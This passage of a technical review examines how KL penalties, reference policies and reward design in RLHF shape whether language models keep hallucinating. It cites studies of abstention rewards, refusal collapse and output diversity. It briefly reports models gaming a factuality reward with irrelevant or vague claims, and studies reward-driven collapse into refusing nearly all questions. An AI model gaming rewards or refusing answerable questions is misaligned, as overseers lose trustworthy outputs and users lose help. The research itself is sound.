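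Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's failures are often too similar to the correct solution to provide a useful contrast. That makes sense when the aim is to write better code in general. But a preference pair can directly address a particular flaw only if the rejected response has the flaw and the preferred one lacks it. Even then, the two responses may differ in many other ways, as Yamamoto and Kawahara found when DPO on another source's answers mostly taught style.

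The mix of preference pairs in the dataset also affects the result. An explicit KL penalty applies to whatever the policy samples, whereas the DPO loss covers only the responses in the dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO and RLHF may therefore produce very different policies, although they share an objective in theory. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too simple to fit every preference. In this example, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, the wrong direction or not at all, depending on how often each pair appears. This happens even though the data cover every pair and every preference comes from the same underlying reward.

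## Whether reward optimization removes false assertions despite the penalty

At the values of β developers usually choose, the optimal policy drops a false assertion once the reward model scores the alternative slightly higher. A real training run may stop long before it reaches that policy, or the reward model may not score the alternative higher. Several experiments have measured false claims before and after reward optimization with a KL penalty.

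### InstructGPT's made-up facts

The oldest figures seem to count against the idea that imitation causes false assertions. OpenAI's labelers looked at responses to closed-domain prompts, such as a request to summarize an article, and marked whether each response contained information that the prompt did not supply. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced the models, reports that GPT-3 made something up in 41% of responses, the SFT model in 8% and InstructGPT in 17%. The SFT model, which was trained only by imitation, made things up about a fifth as often as GPT-3 and about half as often as InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

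The argument from mismatched knowledge concerns facts that the writer knows and the model doesn't. Closed-domain tasks involve no such facts, because the prompt contains everything the writer used. Demonstrations of these tasks therefore teach the model to keep to the supplied text. They made up 27% of InstructGPT's demonstrations. A model can learn to do this well and still invent facts, such as a chemist's birthplace, when it has to answer from memory.

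The rise from 8% to 17% also doesn't isolate the effect of reward optimization, because the SFT model in the chart isn't the one that reward optimization started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model in the chart for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The starting model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty, had made two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. Length may matter too. The labelers marked whole responses, so a longer response had more chances to include something invented, and the contractors' demonstrations for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens. If both models invented things at the same rate per token, InstructGPT responses 2.3 times as long would explain the whole difference.

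The reward is another likely cause. Labelers were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when ranking responses for training, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation. A useful-looking detail that wasn't in the article could therefore have raised a response's score during training and then counted as a hallucination in the evaluation.

TruthfulQA comes closer to testing memory. It has 817 short questions, many of them about popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest SFT model's answers were true 52% of the time, but both true and informative only 27% of the time. The figures for the largest InstructGPT model were 71% and 69%. False answers fell from 48% to 29% with β at 0.02, and the model became less evasive.

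At the smallest size, 1.3 billion parameters, InstructGPT answered 30% of the questions truthfully, compared with 32% for the SFT model. A version trained with the same KL penalty but without the extra updates on pretraining text reached 55%, so those updates, rather than the penalty, seem to have cancelled the gain at this size.

Reward optimization can correct a myth more easily than a false claim about an obscure fact. The training data probably included both the myth and its correction, so the reward only has to move probability from one stored answer to the other. The model has no stored answer for the chemist's birthplace, so it has to learn to decline the question.

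### A reward for responses without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a reward designed to reduce false claims. They trained two finished chat models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They drew prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, keeping only prompts whose answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they stored up to ten relevant web pages.

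During training, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each response with passages from the stored pages. A response earned 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. "I don't know" also earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

They compared Binary RAR with two other rewards: a general quality rating from a language model, and VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the web pages supported. They also tried SFT on the most accurate of eight sampled responses, and DPO on pairs that differed in accuracy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects. The short answers were to questions from PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a graduate-level science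 test. The prompts for these questions told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. AlpacaEval 2 measures general helpfulness.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
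| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR greatly reduced false assertions despite the KL penalty. It more than halved the wrong short answers and removed about two fifths of the wrong claims in long ones. The smaller model improved similarly, with its error rate falling from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones.

Training on the quality judge made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, apparently because the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. *FLAME* (Lin et al.) similarly reports that both SFT and reinforcement learning can add false claims. Training on VeriScore did reduce errors, but the model learned to raise its score with irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong, and its helpfulness dropped by more than 12 points.

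Binary RAR worked mostly by making the model say less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. By contrast, Recall Rewrite, the strict form of knowledge-aligned SFT, roughly halved the number of supported claims, although that experiment used a different model.

The short answers show the same selectivity. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong and declined to answer 8. The trained model got 18 right and 27 wrong and declined 55. When Chen and colleagues required an answer to every question, the trained model's accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% for the original, so training had not removed its factual knowledge.

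### What the penalty did in these runs

The penalty was very small, with β at 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model. Under Binary RAR, abstaining earns a reward of 1, and answering earns an expected reward of q, the probability that the answer is right. If the reference policy answers 98% of the time and β is 0.001, the gate equation implies that the optimal policy answers more often than it abstains only when q is above 99.6%. The trained 8B model still answered 45% of PopQA questions and got 60% of those wrong, so it evidently stopped far from the optimum.

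This calculation is rough. Most of the training prompts were not short quiz questions, so the behavior on PopQA carried over from other prompts. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which makes the effective β even smaller. But the calculation suggests that the length of training was a major reason the model kept answering. Training usually ran for 2,000 steps, and the researchers stopped it early if the score on any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%.

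An ablation shows that the penalty also mattered. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses, which contradicted the web pages less often but scored worse on AlpacaEval. It stayed informative when β was 0.003. The main 8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the ablation presumably used the 4B model.

Binary RAR gives a vague sentence the same reward as a precise and correct one, so only the penalty favored the starting model's informative style. Tripling the penalty coefficient β was enough to keep that style, and the 4B model's false claims in long answers still fell by 28 points.

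The starting model made false assertions easier to remove. Qwen3 had already been through full post-training and could express uncertainty, as Chen and colleagues point out. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same question. If a model declines a question 8% of the time, about half of all groups of eight responses contain at least one "I don't know", compared with fewer than one group in a thousand if it declines one time in 10,000. A model that has just been through SFT on demonstrations that answer every question could therefore be much harder to correct, even with the same reward and the same β.

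### How much abstaining should earn

Rewards for factual questions differ mainly in how they treat abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one earns w and abstaining earns a. Answering has the higher expected reward when

q > (a − w) / (c − w)

The table applies this to several rewards and leaves out the KL penalty.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays when q is above |
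|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Errors cost 1, abstaining is free | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Errors cost 3, abstaining is free | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Errors cost 4.5, abstaining is free | 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Kang and colleagues compared the two rewards that give 2 points for a correct answer. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on TriviaQA, where the model could answer or say "I don't know", and on MMLU, where they added a fifth option for abstaining. Both rewards produced mostly correct answers to familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, while the model with no penalty for abstaining increasingly abstained.

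A guess on MMLU is right about a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 2 · 0.25 − 3 · 0.75 = −1.75. That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so each model learned the better fallback for its reward. This is the same "blind guess" that the researchers found in SFT, except that the reward now determines it. If "I don't know" counts as a failure under the reward, reinforcement learning therefore gives the model a further reason to guess, and lowering β would make it guess more.

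TruthRL (2025) uses a three-way reward that separates wrong answers from abstentions, with a penalty of 1 for an error. According to Che and colleagues, it reduces hallucination without making the model refuse too much. KARL (2026) makes the reward depend on the boundary of the model's knowledge. It had to deal with what it calls an "abstention trap", in which training pushes a model toward declining to answer.

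### When the model refuses everything

Che and colleagues study that trap under the scoring rule behind their gate equation. The rule deducts λ for a wrong answer. The equation gives a sensible equilibrium for a single question, but problems arise when many questions share the same weights.

Suppose λ = 4.5 and the model is right 25% of the time on four fifths of the training questions (the hard ones) and 95% of the time on the rest (the easy ones). Answering is worth −3.1 on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one, so the ideal policy answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. But the average over all questions is −2.4, so any change that makes the model less likely to answer in general raises the reward at first. The model can learn to answer less often overall faster than it learns to tell the two kinds of question apart.

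The KL penalty may not stop the slide, even though the reference policy answers nearly everything, because both the reward and the penalty have little effect when the model rarely answers. In the slope of the gate objective, both are multiplied by σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)), where v is the log-odds of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times.

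For an easy question with β = 0.02 and a reference policy that answers 98% of the time, the reward's push toward answering falls from 0.18 to 0.0007 between those two points. The penalty's pull in the same direction falls from 0.019 to 0.0002, even though the policy is now much farther from the reference. Both fall because the model almost never answers, so training has almost no answers to reward and the penalty is nearly the same for every response the model samples.

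The total penalty for refusing everything is also limited. With the same reference policy and β, it is 0.08 units of reward, far less than the 2.4 units that the model avoids losing by not answering. The KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(ρ ‖ π), would instead grow without limit as the policy stopped giving responses that the reference often gives, and its pull toward the reference wouldn't weaken.

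The collapse can look like success on a training curve, because the average reward starts below zero and rises toward zero as the model answers less. In simulations, the curves for β = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 were almost the same, so tuning β within that range would not have helped.

GRPO can distort the rule further. When answers are rare, a group of responses usually contains at most one, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards gives that answer the same weight whether λ is 1 or 9. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but GRPO then behaves as if λ were 1 and trains it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The same training can therefore suppress good answers while the answer rate is falling and encourage poor ones once answers are rare.

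### Tests of the collapse

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA and PopQA questions. They chose 80% of the questions from those the model got right 15–35% of the time and the other 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

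The researchers tracked 500 questions of the easier kind that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer them fell from 1.000 to less than 0.01 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the facts.

One control run had no reward signal on the hard questions but was otherwise identical. Its median stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 0.000000001. In a matching control run, the reward gradient was 108.

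In a single run, the 7B model eventually recovered from the collapse. Even before training, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. Its probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median then returned to 1.0, although the average across questions reached only 0.65. The collapse is thus not always permanent, but few developers would keep training for 6,000 steps while the model refused nearly every question.

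These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but they don't show that it usually does. The researchers built the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points, and the model signaled whether it was refusing with a single token. They did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions may have been easier on average.

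Binary RAR is harder for the theory to explain. Abstaining earns at least as much reward as answering on every question, so the reward favors general reluctance, yet the model of Chen and colleagues kept answering. Long responses may be part of the reason, because a model can leave out a doubtful claim without refusing the whole request. The early stopping may be another. The short, uninformative responses in the ablation could be a milder form of the same reluctance.

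### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the score is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence c equals the true probability of being correct. Developers choose a threshold after training, and the system says "I don't know" whenever c is below it. Because the model always produces a report, the gradient doesn't vanish as it does when the model stops answering.

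The first part is necessary because the Brier score alone rewards a model for becoming less accurate on hard questions. A model that is right 20% of the time and reports 0.2 scores 0.84 on average. If it is right only 10% of the time and reports 0.1, it scores 0.91. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the averages are 1.24 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. The researchers prove that any α above 1 removes the incentive to become less accurate.

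With the same questions and the 1.5B model, the share of questions that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single 7B run, 98% passed and accuracy reached 94%. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the network's internal state, so they have not shown that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably. With this method, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy that answers everything is no longer a problem during training, because the model is supposed to answer everything.

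### What the reward has to detect

All of these methods need a reward that can detect false claims. Kang and colleagues and Che and colleagues used a program to check short answers against a known answer. A learned reward model has no known answer to check against, and it can lack the same facts as the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so it probably stored fewer obscure facts than the policy it was scoring.

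Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, changing only the labels on unfamiliar examples. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct, and when they were all wrong answers, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as wrong. A reward model that rates unfamiliar answers as correct gives an invented birthplace nearly the same score as the real one. If raters prefer direct answers, it also scores the invented birthplace above "I don't know", and the policy then keeps inventing birthplaces at any β.

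Searching for evidence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Binary RAR penalizes a claim only if a stored web page contradicts it. If none of the pages mentions where the chemist was born, an answer naming any town receives the full reward. Chen and colleagues also discarded prompts with fewer than three stored pages, so the most obscure subjects, about which models invent the most, probably had the least influence on training.

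A reward also can't correct a fault that the training prompts never bring out. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained a false premise. If so, labelers rarely had the chance to prefer a response that rejected a false premise.

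Reward models sometimes have to judge claims they can't check. Kang and colleagues found that overrating such unfamiliar claims did more harm than underrating them. They therefore trained "conservative" reward models, which avoid giving unfamiliar content high scores. Language models trained with these wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries than models trained with SFT or with ordinary reward models.

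## Separating the penalty from the starting point and the reward

Suppose an SFT model answers unfamiliar questions 98% of the time, and still answers more than 90% of them after reward optimization at β = 0.02. Its behavior alone doesn't show why. The reward model's scores can narrow down the cause, because the log-odds rule turns the reward gap between declining and answering into a prediction about the optimal policy:

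- If declining scores 0.03 higher, the optimal policy still answers 92% of the time. The reward favors the correction, but too weakly to overcome the penalty.
- If declining scores 0.5 higher, the optimal policy almost never answers. A model that still does has stopped far short of the optimum, probably because it rarely declined at the start and so had few refusals to learn from.
- If declining scores lower than answering, the reward shares the flaw.

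Researchers can also change one part of training at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the flaw in a training run of ordinary length.

| Main cause of the flaw's survival | Lower β | New reference policy, same initialization | New initialization, same reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Flaw shrinks | Flaw shrinks if the new reference lacks it | Little lasting effect |
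| Initialization | Little effect | Little effect | Flaw shrinks if the new initialization lacks it |
| Reward | Flaw stays or grows | Little effect when β is low | Flaw returns with enough training |

The causes can also combine. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that rarely refuses, so the policy continues to sample few refusals for the reward to reinforce.

When the better behavior is very rare, the starting point can matter much more than the penalty. In the gate model, where the only choice is whether to answer, the time that training without a penalty needs to reach an even split is proportional to

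2v₀ + exp(v₀) − exp(−v₀)

where v₀ is the initial log-odds of answering. This comes to 57 for a model that declines 2% of the time and about 10,000 for one that declines once in 10,000 times, so the second model needs 176 times as much training. By comparison, the reward gap that would bring the optimal policy to an even split at a given β is only 2.4 times as large. Practical algorithms rescale their gradients, which changes the ratio, but rescaling can't help until the model samples a refusal.

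### Staying close without a penalty

A model can keep its old habits even if nothing in the objective penalizes change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For comparison, they ran SFT on the same prompts, and tried dozens of settings for both methods.

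As the RL models improved at the new task, their performance on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of their earlier ability. The study was about forgetting, but whatever preserves a model's skills may also preserve its faults. One of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA, and if its score held steady like the others, the RL models still gave false answers at about the same rate as before.

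To find out why RL changed the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler algorithm that learned only from correct answers were on-policy, meaning they trained on responses sampled from the current model. SFT and SimPO, a preference method, used answers written elsewhere, and SimPO learned from both correct and incorrect ones. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, whether or not they learned from incorrect answers. The model therefore seems to have stayed closer because it trained on its own responses.

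When rewards are either 0 or 1, policy-gradient training without a penalty provably converges, under certain conditions, to the policy that, among those that always earn the reward, is closest to the initialization in KL divergence. If the policy can take any form, this is the initial distribution with the failed responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. The formula for the penalized optimum gives the same policy in the limit as β approaches zero, provided that the initialization is also the reference. In both cases, if the reward ignores a stock opening, the share of correct solutions that begin with it stays the same as in the initial model.

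Real training may do worse than that. The proof assumes that training alternates between keeping only the rewarded samples and fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps give common responses an extra advantage, because the model samples them more often.

Removing the KL penalty could make an inherited habit more common, even if the reward doesn't favor it. Suppose a model has just three possible outputs: a correct solution that begins with "Here are", a correct one that doesn't, and a wrong one. At first, the model is right half the time, and 60% of its correct solutions have the opening. Both kinds of correct solution earn the same reward. If gradient ascent acts directly on the three logits, the numbers that the model converts to probabilities, the opening's share of correct solutions reaches 83% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. A KL penalty would pull that share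 back toward 60%.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty's contribution more directly in *Retaining by Doing* by comparing GRPO with and without it. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured accuracy on other tasks. GRPO caused similarly little forgetting without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.05), except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The gap between RL and SFT was much larger. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks with SFT but improved slightly with GRPO.

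In their experiments, the samples also had to be recent to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers collected once from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it could match the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, with an R² of 0.71 for language models and 0.96 in a small image-classification experiment, but Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments. Both groups agree that on-policy training can preserve earlier behavior without a penalty, though neither counted stock phrases or measured how often the models made claims beyond their knowledge.

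Even with β set to zero, PPO still limits how much the policy can change in each update. A comment on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* suggests that a well-tuned limit can make the penalty unnecessary when training changes the policy only a little.

### Lost variety in OLMo 3

Researchers can use the OLMo 3 models to track a side effect of imitation through an RL stage that had no KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from three lines of training. Think and Instruct went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, while RL-Zero applied RL directly to the pretrained model.

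The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks, from summarization to creative writing. A separate network converted each response to a vector representing its meaning, and the researchers measured semantic diversity as the average distance between these vectors. For Think models, they scored only the final answer and excluded the reasoning before it. The table shows changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity. RL-Zero's change is calculated from the share of diversity it kept.

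| Line of training | SFT | DPO | RL without a KL penalty | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before RL, and RL did little to reverse it. A KL penalty can't explain why the responses stayed so similar during RL, because that stage didn't use one. The RL-Zero results suggest that the starting point matters, since RL from the pretrained model left far more variety than RL from a model that had been through SFT and DPO. Another possible explanation is that the rewards mostly depended on whether a response was correct, so training didn't particularly push the Think and Instruct models to recover the lost variety.

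RL-Zero also learned much less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A model that makes many mistakes can have varied responses partly because it is wrong in many ways, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone. On a test of instruction following, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, which means most of the drop came from less variety among correct responses. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% remained.

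The two SFT figures are not independent, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint. Instruct's 38% loss is what remained after further SFT had restored some variety. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think demonstrations, while Instruct's came from more sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference in loss to Think's narrower range of teachers, but they did not train new models to test this. Because other models wrote most of the demonstrations, some of the sameness may have come from those models' own preference training.

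RL also caused some large changes that don't show up in the averages. On GSM8K, Instruct's RL stage alone removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated probability on the most common correct method. The "Here are" calculation would predict this concentration, and the drop in diversity occurred without a KL penalty.

On creative-writing prompts, the semantic diversity of Think's responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of how many different word sequences they contained rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The final model told more similar stories in more varied wording. These results don't show whether a particular phrase survived RL, because diversity is only one aspect of style. A model could open every story with the same phrase and still tell very different stories.

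Results on TruthfulQA hint at a connection with false assertions. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking the model's single most probable response. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging on the misconception that a question was designed to test. If they are right, repeated sampling makes a false answer look better supported than it is.

### The effect of β on variety

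If the penalty preserves a habit, raising β should keep the policy closer to the reference, and lowering it should let the policy move away. An experiment in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) shows that this doesn't always happen.

"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" describes training LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, with the same SFT model as both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty. At the usual β of 0.05, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Raising β made the summaries less varied and generally worse, in a comparison of β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 with 16 summaries sampled for each of 500 posts. This was unexpected, because a higher β penalizes the model more for moving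 away from the SFT model and so should have restored variety.

The penalized optimum can't explain this, because it approaches the SFT model as β grows, so training must have ended away from that optimum. Perhaps noise in the estimated penalty influenced the updates more at high β, but Kirk and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their result also conflicts with *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 on Gemma 2B increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. That comparison covers a much narrower range of β and a different model.

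A β sweep is therefore weak evidence about the cause of a flaw unless researchers also measure how far each policy moved. If a habit persists at both high and low β, the penalty may be irrelevant, or the change in β may not have had its intended effect. Researchers also can't infer much about false assertions from β's effect on variety, because a model could give 16 different invented birthplaces at one β and the same invented birthplace 16 times at another.

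### Changing the reference or the initialization

In a side experiment for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made GPT-3 the penalty's reference model and kept the initialization fixed. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the extra updates on pretraining text. They report "similar results" whether the penalty measured divergence from GPT-3 or from the SFT-derived model used to start training. With either reference, raising β did not fully restore the lowered reading-comprehension scores, and high values substantially reduced the reward. Mixing in pretraining updates worked better than raising β.

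This suggests that the choice between these two references mattered little for reading comprehension, but the experiment did not measure false assertions. GPT-3 would also be a poor reference for correcting those. Although it had not learned from the demonstrations to answer everything, it also had not learned to decline when it lacked an answer.

The team also varied the initialization, fine-tuning on the demonstrations for one or two passes with pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the mix. The 10% mix did best, but labelers' ratings of the final models didn't seem very sensitive to these choices. However, all the starting models were trained on the same demonstrations, so they probably shared many flaws. A larger difference between starting models might have mattered more.

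*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* compares starting models that differ more. It concerns distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output and may lose some of its rarer behaviors. The paper describes two obstacles to recovering a lost behavior:

- In the "sampling trap", the model almost never produces the behavior, so training has nothing to reward.
- In the "learning trap", the reference gives the behavior such a low probability that the penalty outweighs the reward.

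The first experiment replaces language models with collections of bell curves on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters of points. A larger model covers six, and a distilled model covers three or four. Points near one chosen cluster earn a reward of up to 10. In one procedure, the researchers optimized the distilled model directly. In the other, they optimized the larger model and then distilled it. They ran each procedure with 20 random seeds.

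Optimizing before distillation produced higher rewards and more consistent results with PPO, GRPO and DPO. Even before optimization, the larger model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Giving the distilled model more training did not close the gap, nor did most changes in β.

But the distilled model served as both initialization and reference, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting point. The gap persisted at different values of β, which is some evidence that the penalty was not the only cause. A model with fewer clusters may also be less able to cover a new one without giving up an old one, whatever the penalty.

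The second experiment used two SmolLM2 language models, a larger one with 360 million parameters and a distilled one with 135 million. Both had to continue the word "The", and the reward depended on the probability a third model assigned to the continuation. Across three seeds, optimizing before distilling again gave higher rewards. The optimized larger model did better than the optimized smaller one even before it was distilled.

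This is weaker evidence that a model can't recover a rare behavior. The third model had learned from text that the 360-million-parameter model generated at a low temperature, which favors its most probable outputs. The reward therefore favored sentences that the larger model already tended to write. The two procedures also optimized models of different sizes, with different initializations and references.

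The penalty was also strong in this experiment. Rewards ranged from 0 to about 8.5, so at the chosen β of 0.7, even the largest reward gap would shift the optimal log-odds by only about 12. A behavior that the reference model showed less than once in about 180,000 times would still be in the minority. With the same rewards and β = 0.02, the shift would be more than 400. A learning trap is plausible under these settings, but the experiment doesn't show that the trap is common at the lower values of β that many developers use.

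### Whether the reward shares the flaw

Lowering the penalty or changing the reference can't make a model stop inventing facts if inventing them earns a higher reward. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raised a similar concern about confident tone. Raters may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong, and a reward model trained on their choices can then learn to reward confidence itself.

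The most direct test of the reward model is to have it score pairs of responses that differ only in the flaw. For style, Peng and colleagues did this by rewriting sentences with "not X, but Y" and comparing the scores. For false assertions, one pair could contrast an invented birthplace with "I don't know", and another could contrast it with the correct birthplace. The second pair is useful because a reward model that gives refusals low scores may still score the correct answer above the invented one.

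Pairs written for a test may not resemble what the model produces. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem by drawing several responses to each prompt from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. This involves no training and no KL penalty, so it shows which of the SFT model's existing behaviors score highest.

Kirk and colleagues used this method with 16 responses per prompt. On their measures of wording and meaning, the selected summaries of different posts were about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The RLHF model's summaries were less varied, even though both methods used the same reward model. The reward model's preferences alone don't explain the lower variety, so something in the RL training must have contributed.

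The same approach could test for false assertions. If an SFT model declines unfamiliar questions 2% of the time, about 28% of sets of 16 responses contain at least one refusal. If the reward model almost always ranks a refusal first when a set contains one, selecting the top response raises the refusal rate from 2% to nearly 28%, and the reward isn't what keeps the rate low. If the rate stays near 2% or falls, the reward model doesn't tend to score refusals higher, and changing the reference policy is unlikely to help much at a low β.

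The type of reward can also affect diversity when there is no penalty and the starting point is the same. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of RL-Zero that began from the same pretrained model. The version trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the pretrained model's semantic diversity, while those trained on code kept 88%. The versions were also trained on different prompts, so the rewards may not explain the entire difference.

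### An experiment to separate the causes

No published experiment appears to have kept the initialization fixed, changed only the reference policy, and measured both false assertions and habits of style. The InstructGPT experiment measured reading comprehension instead. Liu, Liu and Cohan changed the reference in DPO, but measured the responses' length and overall quality. The experiments with Binary RAR measured false assertions, but varied β rather than the reference, which was always the starting model.

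An experiment could begin by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model. Model A would learn from demonstrations that answer every question and often open with "Here are". Model B would learn from the same demonstrations, except that "I don't know" would replace answers that the pretrained model lacks, and the openings would vary. Researchers would then train all four combinations of initialization (A or B) and reference (A or B), using the same reward, prompts and number of steps. Two more runs, one from each initialization, would omit the penalty.

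Suppose A answers 98% of unfamiliar questions and B answers 40%, and the reward model scores declining 0.05 higher than answering. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy answers 80% of these questions with A as the reference and 5% with B, regardless of which model training starts from. If the measured rates follow the reference, the penalty is preserving the flaw, but if they follow the initialization, training has stopped too early or sampled too few refusals. With a reward gap of 0.5, the optimal policy almost never answers under either reference, so changing the reference would visibly affect the rates only if training stopped far short of the optimum.

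If the reward ignored the stock opening, the optimal policy at any positive β would use "Here are" as often as the reference does. But the penalty's pull is weak when β is small, so a short run might still mostly reflect the initialization. Without a penalty, the opening could remain as common as it was at the start or become more common. A reference that has little influence on false assertions could still determine much of the style, which is a reason to measure both flaws in the same runs.

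Runs that start from one model and use another as the reference need an extra control. If training starts from A with B as the reference, the penalty applies from the first step, and the policy will move toward B even if every response earns the same reward. Researchers could measure this movement by training with a constant reward. They would also need several random seeds and a record of each policy's final divergence from both models.

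## Changing the anchor, the penalty or the demonstrations

Developers who think a KL penalty is preserving a flaw can replace the reference policy, update it during training, penalize some changes less than others, or drop the penalty. They can also correct the demonstrations before training the reference policy on them. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on reward, mathematics or code, and rarely on false assertions or style, so this section infers some of their effects from the log-odds rule.

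### Another fixed reference

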